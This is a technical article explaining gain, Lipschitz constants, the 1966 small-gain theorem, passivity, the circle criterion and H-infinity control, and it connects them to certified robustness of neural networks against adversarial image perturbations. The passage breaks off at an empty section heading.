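# Small-gain theorems, H-infinity norms and Lipschitz bounds: from control theory to neural network robustness

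## Gain, norms and Lipschitz constants

Robust control is the branch of control theory that deals with machines and processes engineers know only approximately. For example, an autopilot designer has a model of the aircraft, but the model omits much of the flexing of the wings, and nobody knows in advance which gusts the aircraft will meet. From the 1960s on, control theorists handled this uncertainty by bounding how much each part of a system could amplify its input, then using those bounds to prove properties of the whole system.

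Machine-learning researchers ran into a similar problem in 2013 and 2014, when they found that changes too small for a person to see could make a neural network misclassify a picture. They too began to bound amplification. The two groups use much of the same mathematics, though control theorists speak of gain and machine-learning researchers speak of the Lipschitz constant.

### Signals, systems and feedback loops

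A signal is a quantity that varies with time, such as a voltage or the speed of a car, or a list of several such quantities. *Input–Output Stability* (Teel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2011) defines a dynamical system as anything that produces an output signal for each input signal, regardless of what happens inside. A car is a system with the throttle setting as input and the speed as output. Most physical systems have memory. The car's speed now, for example, depends on what the throttle did half a minute ago. A rule that doubles its input at each moment is a system without memory.

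A feedback loop arises when a system's output influences its input. In cruise control, a device measures the car's speed and sets the throttle, which changes the speed the device measures next. Control engineers call the car the plant and the device the controller. A hill is a disturbance, an input from outside the loop.

In a loop, two systems feed each other. If they produce the outputs y1 and y2, the first receives d1 + y2 and the second receives d2 + y1, where d1 and d2 are disturbances. Loops are harder to analyse than chains because each output depends on the other. Teel and colleagues point out that the loop's equations may not have a solution. For example, if both systems pass their inputs on unchanged, then y1 = d1 + d2 + y1, which is impossible unless d1 + d2 = 0. When a solution exists, the main question is whether the loop is stable, which roughly means that small disturbances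 produce only small responses.

### Measuring size

To say that a disturbance is small, one needs a measure of size, which mathematicians call a norm. For a vector x = (x1, ..., xn) the usual choice is the Euclidean length

‖x‖ = √(x1² + ... + xn²),

so that (3, 4) has length 5. For a signal the usual choice extends the same idea over time: square the length of the signal at every moment, add up the squares and take the root. If time runs in steps k = 0, 1, 2, ..., this gives the l2 norm, ‖u‖ = √(Σ |u(k)|²). If time runs continuously, an integral replaces the sum and the result is the L2 norm. Engineers call both the energy norm, because the power in an electrical resistor is proportional to the square of the voltage.

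A signal that equals 1 for N steps and 0 afterwards has energy norm √N. A signal that equals 1 forever has infinite energy, so control theorists cut signals off at a finite time and study what happens as that time grows.

Size can also be measured with other norms, such as the maximum norm, which is a vector's largest entry in absolute value. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph (32 by 32 pixels, three colours) changes by 0.01, the change has maximum norm 0.01 but Euclidean length 0.55. A limit on amplification in one norm applies in another only after a correction, which can be large. Euclidean length and the energy norm are the defaults below.

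### Gain

The gain of a system is the largest factor by which it can multiply the size of its input signal, over all inputs. In symbols, as in LTH's *Input–output stability*, a set of lecture slides from the engineering faculty of Lund University,

γ(S) = sup ‖S(u)‖ / ‖u‖,

where u runs over all non-zero signals of finite energy. The supremum, sup, is the smallest number that no ratio exceeds; it need not be a value that any single input attains. A system that multiplies its input by a constant α has gain |α|.

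A matrix's gain can depend on the direction of its input, so the definition needs the word "largest". Boyd and Lall, in their Stanford lecture *Matrix norm*, call the ratio ‖Ax‖ / ‖x‖ the gain of the matrix A in the direction x. Take A = diag(3, 0.5), which multiplies the first entry by 3 and the second by 0.5. The vector (1, 0) becomes (3, 0), a gain of 3. The vector (0, 1) becomes (0, 0.5), a gain of 0.5. The vector (1, 1), of length 1.41, becomes (3, 0.5), of length 3.04, a gain of 2.15. Only vectors along the first axis attain the maximum of 3. This maximum is the spectral norm of A. It equals the largest singular value of A, which is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. Here AᵀA = diag(9, 0.25), and √9 = 3.

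A system with memory can amplify by accumulation. Consider

x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + u(k), starting from x(0) = 0,

with u as input and x as output. Each step adds only u, and a tenth of what was there before leaks away. Yet the gain is 10. If the input stays at 1, the output climbs until the leak balances the inflow, which happens at x = 10. The energy norm also counts the slow climb at the start, so the ratio of norms depends on how long the input lasts:

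| Input equal to 1 for | Output norm / input norm |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 2.29 |
| 10 steps | 6.19 |
| 100 steps | 9.51 |
| 1,000 steps | 9.95 |

No input is amplified by more than a factor of 10. Unrolling the recursion gives x(k) = u(k−1) + 0.9 u(k−2) + 0.81 u(k−3) + ..., a weighted sum of delayed copies of the input. Delaying a signal does not change its norm, and the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so ‖x‖ ≤ (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) ‖u‖ = 10 ‖u‖.

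If u instead alternates between 1 and −1, the output settles into an alternation of size 1/1.9, about 0.53. The amplification depends on the input's frequency, as it depended on the input's direction for the matrix. For every stable linear system whose behaviour does not change with time, the gain is the highest amplification at any frequency, which control theorists call the H-infinity norm. *Graphical Nonlinear System Analysis* (Chaffey, Forni and Sepulchre, 2021) gives the general form of the same limit process, using ever longer stretches of a pure oscillation in place of the constant input.

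### Incremental gain and the Lipschitz constant

Gain compares an input with zero. Often the more useful comparison is between two inputs, say the same photograph with and without a little noise. The incremental gain of a system applies the ratio to differences:

sup ‖S(u1) − S(u2)‖ / ‖u1 − u2‖, over all pairs of distinct inputs.

Chaffey and colleagues credit the idea to the control theorist George Zames, who noticed that the amplification of a nonlinear system generally depends on the input. For a linear system, the gain and the Lipschitz constant are equal, because S(u1) − S(u2) = S(u1 − u2) and the difference of two inputs is another input.

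The gain and incremental gain of a nonlinear system can be very different. The function f(x) = x sin x, applied separately at each moment, has a gain of 1 because |sin x| ≤ 1, so the output is never larger in magnitude than the input. But near x = 100π ≈ 314.16, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by about 31. This factor grows without limit as x increases, so the incremental gain is infinite. Systems with memory can also have a finite gain but no finite incremental gain. *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities* (2025) explains that when two inputs continue forever and their difference has finite energy, the difference between their outputs may still have infinite energy. In practice, a finite gain can ensure that a system settles towards one fixed point, whereas a finite incremental gain makes its trajectories converge towards one another. *Linear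 Parameter-Varying Control of Nonlinear Systems based on Incremental Stability* (2019) argues from this that gain alone cannot guarantee that a nonlinear system will follow a changing target.

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest L such that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that moving the input by any distance d moves the output by at most L times d. It is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a German mathematician who used an inequality of this kind in an 1864 study of Fourier series. For a differentiable function with a single number as output, the Lipschitz constant is the maximum length of its gradient.

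For a function without memory, the incremental gain equals the Lipschitz constant L. At each moment the two outputs differ by at most L times the difference between the inputs. Squaring and summing over time preserves this inequality, so the incremental gain is at most L. To show that it is also at least L, choose two values a and b whose outputs are L times as far apart as a and b, or as close to that as desired. Let one input signal equal a and the other b for a single step, and let both be zero afterwards. The inputs and outputs then differ only in that step, so the ratio of the output difference to the input difference is L, or as close to L as desired. This argument fails for a system with memory, because an input difference at one step can affect later outputs. In the leaky accumulator above, a difference that lasts one step already produces a ratio of 2.29.

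A Lipschitz bound is any proven upper limit on a function's Lipschitz constant, so it can be larger than the constant itself. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, found that earlier literature gave the constant of the sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), as 1. The correct constant is 1/4, the sigmoid's steepest slope, so 1 is a valid bound but four times the constant.

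### Gains along a chain

When the output of one system becomes the input of the next, their gains multiply. If S1 has gain γ1 and S2 has gain γ2, then

‖S2(S1(u))‖ ≤ γ2 ‖S1(u)‖ ≤ γ2 γ1 ‖u‖.

The same two steps, applied to differences, work for incremental gains and Lipschitz constants. The result is an upper bound, which the chain reaches only if the first system turns the input it amplifies most into the signal that the second amplifies most.

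The product of the gains can equal the gain of a chain of matrices or far exceed it. Applying diag(3, 0.5) twice multiplies the first axis by 3 each time, so the chain has gain 9, which equals the product. If diag(0.5, 3) follows diag(3, 0.5), the product is still 9, but the chain multiplies every vector by exactly 1.5, because each matrix shrinks the axis that the other stretches. For ten matrices alternating between these two, the product is 59,049 and the true gain is about 7.6.

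The product of two gains can likewise overestimate the gain of the combined system when the two systems respond most strongly at different frequencies. The system x(k+1) = −0.9 x(k) + u(k) also has gain 10, but it responds most strongly to an alternating input, while the earlier accumulator responds most strongly to a constant one. In series, the two have a gain of about 5.3, although the product of their gains is 100.

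### Adversarial examples

A neural network is a chain of this kind. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of learned numbers, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple function to every entry, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest-scoring class.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets it wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarial examples as the worst-case version of noisy inputs. It traces their systematic study to Battista Biggio and colleagues, who in 2013 treated evading a classifier as a minimization problem, and to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who observed the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term.

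Ordinary noise rarely does such damage. For example, suppose the score is a weighted sum of n input numbers. A disturbance aligned with the weights changes the score by the length of the weight vector times the length of the disturbance. A random disturbance of the same length is spread over all n directions and typically changes the score by only 1/√n as much. For the small colour photograph with its 3,072 numbers, the worst disturbance is about 55 times as effective as a typical one. A network can therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still have a large Lipschitz constant.

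Brau and colleagues plot such a case for ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, around one photograph from CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset of small images. The top class scores 10.2 points higher than the runner-up. Along the worst direction, this lead vanishes after a move of about 0.07 in Euclidean length, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2/0.07, or roughly 146. An attack therefore gives a lower bound on the constant, but a defender needs an upper bound. Dividing the lead by that upper bound gives a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the predicted class. A smaller bound gives a larger radius.

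### Sufficient conditions and exact ones

A condition is sufficient if the desired conclusion holds whenever the condition does, and exact if the conclusion also fails whenever the condition fails. Most results about gains and Lipschitz bounds are only sufficient, so the conclusion may still hold when the condition fails. Control theorists call the gap between what a sufficient condition can prove and what is true its conservatism.

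In an example from the LTH slides, a linear system with transfer function 2/(s+1)² and gain 2 is in a loop with a device that multiplies the output by a constant K and subtracts the result from the input. The small-gain theorem, which requires only that the product of the two gains be below 1, proves this loop stable for K from 0 up to 1/2. Nyquist's exact test for linear loops proves it stable for every K ≥ 0.

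The theorem does not cover the lost range because a gain measures how large a response can be but not its sign. A proof from gains alone must therefore also cover a device that adds K times the output instead of subtracting it, and with that device the loop fails at K = 1/2.

Engineers accept conservative tests because exact ones are hard to carry out. Teel and colleagues state an exact condition for the stability of a loop, in terms of every input–output pair that its two components can produce, but note that people seldom apply it directly because characterizing all those pairs is so difficult. Exact tests are also hard for neural networks. As Brau and colleagues recount, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding exactly whether a ReLU network is robust at a given input is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as the network grows.

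Control engineers and machine-learning researchers both study worst-case amplification, but for different reasons. Engineers cannot model the plant exactly. *The Legacy of George Zames* (1998), a memorial article by his colleagues, recalls his hope of judging a system's behaviour from "coarse information", without details of its internal structure, and a gain is information of that sort. Machine-learning researchers know every parameter of a network but cannot predict how millions of them will act together. In both fields, good behaviour on typical inputs is little assurance about the worst case. An attacker can search for the most damaging direction, and in an unstable feedback loop the signal circulates until its fastest-growing component dominates, even without an attacker. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) combines the two lines of work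 by placing a network in a feedback loop and using a Lipschitz bound on the network to limit the incremental gain of the whole system.

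## The small-gain theorem of 1966

By the 1930s engineers had an exact stability test for one kind of feedback loop. Harry Nyquist of Bell Labs worked with linear systems that do not change over time. Such a system turns an oscillation into another of the same frequency, scaled and delayed. A complex number G(jω) records the scaling and delay at each frequency ω, and Nyquist plotted these numbers as a curve. Suppose the system is stable, and a controller multiplies its output by a constant k > 0 and subtracts the result from the input. Then the loop is stable exactly when the curve does not encircle the point −1/k.

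Many real loops fall outside this theory. For example, a valve opens only so far, and an amplifier's gain drifts as it warms up. In 1949 the Soviet control theorist Mark Aizerman considered loops containing a nonlinear element whose graph lies between two straight lines through the origin, with slopes k1 and k2. He conjectured that such a loop is stable if it is stable with every constant gain between k1 and k2 in the element's place. The conjecture is false. Some loops are stable with every such gain, but with the nonlinear element they oscillate forever from certain starting points.

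The shortcut also fails for gains that vary with time. Take

x(k+1) = 1.5 x(k) + d x(k−1).

For any constant d between −1 and −0.5, x decays to zero. If d instead alternates between three steps at −0.95 and three at −0.55, x grows by about 10 per cent every six steps, even though both values are in that range. The loop oscillates with a period of about twelve steps, so the switching cycle adds energy twice per oscillation, as a child does when pumping a swing.

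Control theorists had a method for such loops, due to Aleksandr Lyapunov, which requires finding an energy-like function of the state that always decreases. Irwin Sandberg, also at Bell Labs, complained in *A Frequency-Domain Condition for the Stability of Feedback Systems* (1964) that this method had produced no definitive theory for even the simplest loops with a time-varying nonlinear part. He wanted something like Nyquist's test, which engineers could apply to measured data when a system was too complicated to analyse. George Zames, then at MIT, had a similar aim. In *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* (1966), he observed that stability in Nyquist's setting depends roughly on how much the loop amplifies and delays a signal, and set out to show that similar considerations govern feedback loops in general.

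### The theorem and its proof

Let S1 and S2 be two systems in a loop with outside inputs u1 and u2. The signals that enter the two systems are

e1 = u1 − S2 e2
e2 = u2 + S1 e1.

Write ‖e‖_T for the norm of a signal cut off at time T. The theorem has three hypotheses:

- The loop has a solution, and its signals have finite norm up to any finite time T.
- S1 and S2 have finite gains g1 and g2, so that ‖S1 e‖_T ≤ g1 ‖e‖_T and ‖S2 e‖_T ≤ g2 ‖e‖_T for every signal e and every T.
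- g1 g2 < 1.

The conclusion is that inputs of finite norm produce signals of finite norm everywhere in the loop, with an explicit bound. For the proof, take norms in the two equations. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so

‖e1‖_T ≤ ‖u1‖_T + g2 ‖e2‖_T
‖e2‖_T ≤ ‖u2‖_T + g1 ‖e1‖_T.

Substitute the second inequality into the first:

‖e1‖_T ≤ ‖u1‖_T + g2 ‖u2‖_T + g1 g2 ‖e1‖_T.

Move the last term to the left and divide by 1 − g1 g2, which is positive:

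‖e1‖_T ≤ (‖u1‖_T + g2 ‖u2‖_T) / (1 − g1 g2).

The right-hand side never exceeds its value for the complete inputs, so the bound survives as T grows without limit:

‖e1‖ ≤ (‖u1‖ + g2 ‖u2‖) / (1 − g1 g2).

The same argument with the roles exchanged gives ‖e2‖ ≤ (‖u2‖ + g1 ‖u1‖) / (1 − g1 g2).

The step that moves a term to the left needs the cut-off at T. In an unstable loop ‖e1‖ is infinite, so without the cut-off the inequality would read "infinity is at most infinity", which implies nothing. The factor 1/(1 − g1 g2) is the sum 1 + g1 g2 + (g1 g2)² + ..., with one term for each lap of the loop.

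The proof does not assume linearity or depend on the internal structure of either system. A delay has gain 1, so a loop that satisfies the theorem's condition remains stable however long the feedback is delayed.

Teel and colleagues use the theorem to justify a common simplification, in which a designer computes a command from the plant's state as if the actuator, such as a motor or valve, responded instantly. In reality the actuator lags behind the command. The resulting error disturbs the plant, which changes the command, and the changing command causes more error, so the neglected dynamics form a loop. Let γ1 be the gain from the actuator's error to the command's rate of change. For a simple lag with time constant ε, the gain from that rate of change back to the error is ε, and the loop is stable if ε γ1 < 1. If γ1 is 5 per second, the loop is stable for any actuator with a time constant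 below 0.2 seconds, and the designer needs no further details about the actuator.

### Differences instead of sizes

The proof above assumes that the loop has a solution. If g1 and g2 are incremental gains instead, the existence of a solution becomes part of the conclusion. Combine the two loop equations into one:

e1 = F(e1), where F(e) = u1 − S2(u2 + S1 e).

For any two candidate signals, ‖F(e) − F(e′)‖ ≤ g1 g2 ‖e − e′‖. If g1 g2 < 1, F is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two signals by at least a fixed factor. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one solution of finite energy, provided S1 and S2 turn the zero signal into signals of finite energy. Applying F repeatedly to any initial guess converges to this solution. If g1 g2 = 0.5, ten applications cut the error by a factor of more than 1,000.

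Applying the earlier proof to differences also shows that a small change in the inputs causes only a proportionately small change in the loop's signals. Zames called this property continuity and proved results about it alongside those on boundedness. *An Observation Concerning the Application of the Contraction-Mapping Fixed-Point Theorem* (Sandberg, 1965) used the same measure under the name "Lipshitz norm".

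### A loop with gain 10

The leaky accumulator x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + u(k) has gain 10. Its input is u(k) = d x(k) + w(k), where w is a disturbance and d is a constant known only approximately. The feedback term d x(k) has gain |d|, so the theorem proves stability for |d| < 0.1.

The closed loop is x(k+1) = (0.9 + d) x(k) + w(k), which is stable when 0.9 + d lies between −1 and 1, that is, for d between −1.9 and 0.1. The theorem guarantees stability only for d between −0.1 and 0.1, a tenth of that interval. Its upper limit is exact, and so is its bound on the plant's input when d is positive. For d = 0.05, it limits the input to twice the size of w, and a constant w held for long enough comes as close to that factor as desired. The theorem is conservative only for negative d, where the feedback opposes the accumulation.

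A rearrangement recovers the rest. Write d = −0.9 + δ and count the known part, −0.9 x(k), as belonging to the plant. The plant becomes

x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) − 0.9 x(k) + v(k) = v(k), with v(k) = δ x(k) + w(k).

This plant is a delay of one step, with gain 1, so the theorem now requires |δ| < 1. That is exactly the interval from −1.9 to 0.1. No signal in the loop has changed, only the line between plant and feedback. Control theorists call the step loop shifting. The amount shifted matters:

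| Amount moved into the plant | Gain of the shifted plant | Values of d that the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | −1.1 to 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −1.9 to 0.1 |
| 1.2 | 1.43 | −1.9 to −0.5 |

The shifted theorem also covers more kinds of feedback than the calculation with constants, because δ only needs a gain below 1. The feedback can be any nonlinear, time-varying rule whose output always stays within r|x| of −0.9x, for some fixed r < 1. For example, it could jump between −1.8x and 0 in any pattern.

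The fixed r is essential. If d(k) = 0.1 − 1/(k+2)², for example, d(k) is below 0.1 at every step but approaches 0.1 as k grows. Without a disturbance, x(k) then converges to half its starting value instead of zero.

### Cones, sectors and the circle criterion

Zames built the shift into a definition. A system lies in a cone with centre c and radius r if every input e and its output y satisfy ‖y − c e‖ ≤ r ‖e‖. A gain bound is the special case c = 0. An element without memory meets this condition if the inequality holds at each moment, which means that its graph lies between the lines of slope c − r and c + r, a region engineers call a sector. Aizerman's conjecture concerns the same region, but Zames proved his stability result.

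For a linear plant G and a feedback element in the sector, the condition becomes a picture. Moving c into the plant turns G into G/(1 + cG), and the theorem requires this to be stable with gain below 1/r. At each frequency that means

|G / (1 + cG)| < 1/r, or equivalently |1/G + c| > r.

So 1/G must stay out of the disc of radius r around −c. Taking reciprocals maps this disc to another, so if the slopes a = c − r and b = c + r are both positive, the Nyquist curve G(jω) must stay out of the disc whose diameter runs from −1/a to −1/b on the real axis. This is the circle criterion. If the plant is unstable on its own, the curve must also encircle the disc counterclockwise once for each unstable mode. As a and b approach each other, the disc shrinks to a point and the criterion becomes Nyquist's test. Zames (1966) treated these circles and sectors in *On the input-output stability of time-varying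 nonlinear feedback systems. II*. *On the Boundedness of Solutions of Nonlinear Integral Equations* (1965) had already given a Nyquist-like condition for inputs that are bounded but may have infinite energy.

Teel and colleagues apply the criterion to the unstable plant G(s) = 175 / ((s − 1)(s + 4)²). A disc of radius 2.2 around −8.1 fits inside the left loop of its Nyquist curve. The disc crosses the real axis at −10.3 and −5.9, so the criterion proves stability for every memoryless feedback element with slopes between 0.097 and 0.17. (The chapter prints 0.214 to 0.372, which is too large by a factor of 2.2 and does not match its own disc.)

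For the leaky accumulator, 1/G = z − 0.9, where z runs over the unit circle. The distance from 1/G to −0.9 is therefore 1 at every frequency, so a single disc describes the plant perfectly and the shift lost nothing.

For the swing-like loop x(k+1) = 1.5 x(k) + d x(k−1), the theorem covers only half of the range that is safe for constant d. Shifting the centre to d = −0.75 leaves a plant of gain 8, so the theorem covers variations of up to 0.125 either way, or d between −0.875 and −0.625. Constant values are safe up to 0.25 either way. The destabilizing pattern of −0.95 and −0.55 stays within 0.2 of the centre, so much of the interval that the theorem excludes is unsafe when d varies.

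### When the condition is also necessary

For about ten years control theorists treated these results as tools for nonlinear loops. Zames (1996), in *Input-output feedback stability and robustness, 1959-85*, writes that interest in nonlinear stability dominated the first part of that period and interest in robustness the second. According to Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, theorists before 1975 still regarded the small-gain theorem as an "exotic plaything". In 1976 Michael Safonov and Michael Athans applied the Zames–Sandberg methods to linear loops to find out how much error in the plant model a controller could tolerate. Here S1 is the part of the loop that the engineer knows, and S2 is the uncertainty, about which she knows only that its gain is at most some α.

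The condition then becomes exact. Suppose S1 is linear and does not change with time, and at some frequency it amplifies by 1/α or more. Then some S2 of gain at most α returns an oscillation of that frequency at its original size and with the right timing, so the oscillation continues with no outside input. For the leaky accumulator with |d| ≤ 0.1, the constant d = 0.1 is such an S2. For the swing-like loop with centre −0.75, no constant of size 0.125 can sustain an oscillation, but a feedback system with memory and gain 0.125 can, by returning the oscillation with the right shift.

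Khong and van der Schaft (2017) state the result as an equivalence in *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps*. A single finite bound on the closed loop's gain holds for every S2 of gain at most α if and only if S1 has gain below 1/α. They prove this for linear S1, including certain time-varying systems, and allow S2 to be nonlinear.

A converse is stronger when the set of allowed uncertainties is smaller, because the destabilizing uncertainty must come from that set. The proofs in *Converse Theorems for Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2019) construct a destabilizing S2 that is linear and time-invariant. Shamma (1991), in *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems*, extended necessity to nonlinear plants with nonlinear, time-varying uncertainty. To do so, he replaced the gain with an "asymptotic gain" and required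 the plant to have fading memory, which means roughly that the distant past has little effect on the present output.

These results all concern a class of uncertainties. If a plant fails the test, some S2 within the gain limit destabilizes the loop, but the S2 in the actual machine may not. If an engineer knows something beyond the gain, such as the sign of the feedback, the class is smaller and the condition is no longer necessary.

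### Passivity

An engineer may know that friction always opposes motion without knowing its strength well enough to get a useful gain bound. Zames's third theorem uses this kind of knowledge. A system with input e and output y is passive if the sum (or integral) of e·y up to any cut-off time is nonnegative. The term comes from electrical circuits, where e can be a voltage, y a current and e·y the power a component absorbs. A passive component never gives out more energy than it has taken in. A system is output strictly passive if the sum is at least ε‖y‖² for some ε > 0.

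Write ⟨e, y⟩ for the sum and put y1 = S1 e1, y2 = S2 e2. In the loop above,

⟨e1, y1⟩ + ⟨e2, y2⟩ = ⟨u1 − y2, y1⟩ + ⟨u2 + y1, y2⟩ = ⟨u1, y1⟩ + ⟨u2, y2⟩,

because the two cross terms cancel. If both systems are output strictly passive with the same ε, the left side is at least ε‖y‖², where y stands for the two outputs together. The right side is at most ‖u‖ ‖y‖. Hence ‖y‖ ≤ ‖u‖/ε, and no product of gains appears anywhere. For example, the lag 1/(s + 1) in a loop with a negative feedback of 1,000 is stable by this theorem, although the gains multiply to 1,000.

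The converse also holds here. Khong and van der Schaft prove that a linear system of a certain class is stable in a loop with every passive system, with one common bound on the gain, only if it is output strictly passive. Their motivation is robots that push against unknown but usually passive surroundings. In their example, the robot is a mass with velocity v and damping −dv, in contact with a spring. If d is negative, a frictionless spring is enough to make the motion grow.

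Passivity is less robust than gain, because a short delay can destroy passivity at high frequencies. In *A Stability Result for Interconnections of Nonlinear Systems*, Griggs, Anderson and colleagues (2007) recall that some convergence proofs for adaptive controllers, which tune themselves in operation, assumed passivity. Fast dynamics left out of the models break this assumption in real plants, and the controllers misbehaved in simulations as a result.

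They also give a loop that neither theorem covers, made of 3/((s+1)(s+2)) and 13/((s+3)(s+4)). The gains are 1.5 and 1.08, so their product is above 1, and neither system is passive at high frequencies. But both are passive at frequencies up to 1.4 radians per second, and both have gain below 1 from 1.0 upwards. So at every frequency either both systems are passive or both have gain below 1, and the loop is stable. Their own theorem extends this combination to nonlinear systems. Multipliers, which weight a condition differently at different frequencies, are a more systematic way to use the same idea.

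### Gains that depend on size

A single number g sometimes describes amplification poorly. An element that turns s into e^s − 1 has no finite gain, yet it is harmless for small signals. In *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*, Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994) replace the number with an increasing function γ with γ(0) = 0. A signal whose largest value over time is s may produce an output of size up to γ(s). The condition g1 g2 < 1 becomes γ1(γ2(s)) < s for all s > 0, with some margin. They credit this condition to Iven Mareels and David Hill, and extend it to account for the starting state, whose effect must fade with time. They also show that if the condition holds only for signals above a certain size, the loop's outputs still end up within a bounded region.

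Teel and colleagues analyze a loop containing the exponential element. A linear system receives its input through a limiter, which cuts every signal off at 1. Suppose the system's output can then reach at most 2. That output passes through ε(e^s − 1) and a lag before returning to the limiter. The returning signal is at most ε(e² − 1), and the loop is stable if this is below 1, the level at which the limiter acts, so any positive ε < 0.157 is enough. The 1966 theorem cannot prove stability for any positive ε, because the exponential element has infinite gain.

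## H-infinity control: designing against the worst disturbance

The small-gain theorem tests an existing loop design. H-infinity control uses the same idea to choose a controller that makes the loop's worst-case amplification small. It grew out of dissatisfaction with the leading design method of the 1960s and 1970s, which minimized an average.

### Optimal on average

In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, the designer models disturbances as random noise with known statistics and minimizes the average of a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. The optimal controller uses a Kalman filter to estimate the plant's state from noisy measurements, then multiplies the estimate by a fixed matrix to get the command.

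If the controller can measure the whole state, no filter is necessary, and the loop tolerates an actuator that delivers anything from half the commanded strength upwards. Engineers wanted to know what margin remained with the filter in the loop. The entire abstract of Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, reads "There are none." He proved it with a plant that has two states:

x1' = x1 + x2 + w
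x2' = x2 + u + w
y = x1 + v

Here x' is the rate of change of x, u is the command, y is the measurement, and w and v are random noises with intensities σ and 1. The cost is the average of q(x1 + x2)² + u². The optimal command is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects each estimate by d = 2 + √(4 + σ) times its error in predicting y.

If the actuator delivers m·u instead of u, the polynomial whose roots are the loop's growth rates has the constant term 1 + (1 − m)df. Stability requires this term to be positive, so the loop becomes unstable once m exceeds 1 + 1/(df). An actuator 5.6 per cent too strong is enough when q = σ = 1, and one 0.09 per cent too strong is enough when q = σ = 1,000. Doyle noted that designers had often raised q and σ because they thought it made a loop less sensitive.

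His example rules out a general guarantee, but many LQG designs are robust. In this plant, the designer can restore most of the margin by assuming sufficiently intense noise that enters only through x2, as an actuator disturbance would.

### Why Zames chose the worst case

Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, objected to a different part of the method, its assumption that the designer knows the disturbance's spectrum. Often the designer knows only that the disturbance belongs to some set. In audio design, for example, it may be any one of many narrow-band signals between 20 and 20,000 hertz, and a design for a signal spread evenly over that band can do badly against a single tone. Zames also wanted to describe an imperfectly known plant as a ball of possible plants around a nominal one. Gains suit this purpose because the gain of a chain of systems is at most the product of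 their gains, whereas LQG's average-type norm gives no such simple estimate.

Zames proposed minimizing the gain of the sensitivity function, S = 1/(1 + PC) for a plant P and controller C, which is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance on the plant's output. The unweighted gain is useless as a target because every real plant responds less and less at high frequencies, so S approaches 1 there and its peak is at least 1 whatever the controller. Zames therefore multiplied S by a weight W that is large only at the frequencies that matter.

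He found that without plant uncertainty the only obstacle to making the weighted sensitivity small is the plant's zeros in the right half-plane, the points s0 with positive real part where P(s0) = 0. A plant with such a zero on the positive real axis first moves the wrong way, as an aircraft may dip briefly when the pilot pulls its nose up. At s0 the sensitivity equals 1 for every stabilizing controller. The magnitude of a smooth, bounded function on the right half-plane never exceeds its peak on the frequency axis, so the peak of |WS| is at least |W(s0)|.

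### The norm as a peak and as a gain

For a stable linear system with frequency response G(jω), the H-infinity norm is

‖G‖∞ = sup over ω of σmax(G(jω)),

where σmax is the spectral norm of the matrix G(jω). For a single input and output it is the highest point of the amplification curve. The H stands for Hardy spaces, families of functions that are smooth on the right half-plane, and the infinity sign marks a maximum. Stability is part of the definition. The unstable system 1/(s − 1) has a curve that peaks at 1, but its output grows without limit, so it has no H-infinity norm.

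The norm equals the worst-case energy gain by Parseval's theorem, which allows one to compute a signal's energy from its frequency components. If ŵ(jω) is the component of the input w at frequency ω, the output z satisfies

‖z‖² = (1/2π) ∫ |G(jω) ŵ(jω)|² dω ≤ ‖G‖∞² · (1/2π) ∫ |ŵ(jω)|² dω = ‖G‖∞² ‖w‖².

So G amplifies no input by more than a factor of ‖G‖∞. An oscillation at the peak frequency, in the input direction that G amplifies most there, is amplified by a factor as close to ‖G‖∞ as desired if it lasts long enough. LQG instead minimizes the H2 norm, which adds up |G(jω)|² over all frequencies, so a tall, narrow peak may contribute little to it.

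Narrow peaks also make the H-infinity norm hard to compute by sampling frequencies. The lightly damped system 1/(s² + 0.002s + 1) has a peak of 500 at frequency 1, but sampling only at frequencies 0.95 and 1.05 gives about 10. *On Computing the H_infinity-norm of a Transfer Matrix* (Boyd, Balakrishnan and Kabamba, 1988) replaces sampling with bisection on the value of the norm, which is faster and has guaranteed accuracy.

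Their method rests on a yes-or-no test. For a stable system x' = Ax + Bw, z = Cx and a candidate level g, form the matrix

H = [A, BBᵀ/g²; −CᵀC, −Aᵀ],

where the semicolon separates two rows of blocks. H has an eigenvalue jω on the imaginary axis exactly when g is a singular value of G(jω). If g lies above the peak, no such frequency exists. If g is at or below the peak, some frequency reaches it, because the largest singular value falls continuously from its peak to zero as ω grows.

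For the system x' = −1.414x + w with z = 2.613x, the eigenvalues of H are ±√(2 − 6.83/g²). For g = 2 they are ±0.54, both real, so the norm is below 2. For g = 1.5 they are ±1.02j, so the amplification at frequency 1.02 is exactly 1.5 and the norm is at least 1.5. Halving the interval between 1.5 and 2 ten times locates the norm, 1.848, to within 0.0005. An improvement from 1990 also uses the crossing frequencies, where the amplification equals g. It evaluates the amplification midway between neighbouring crossings and takes the largest value as the next g. Here the midpoint of −1.02 and 1.02 is 0, where the amplification is 1.848, the norm itself.

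### The standard problem

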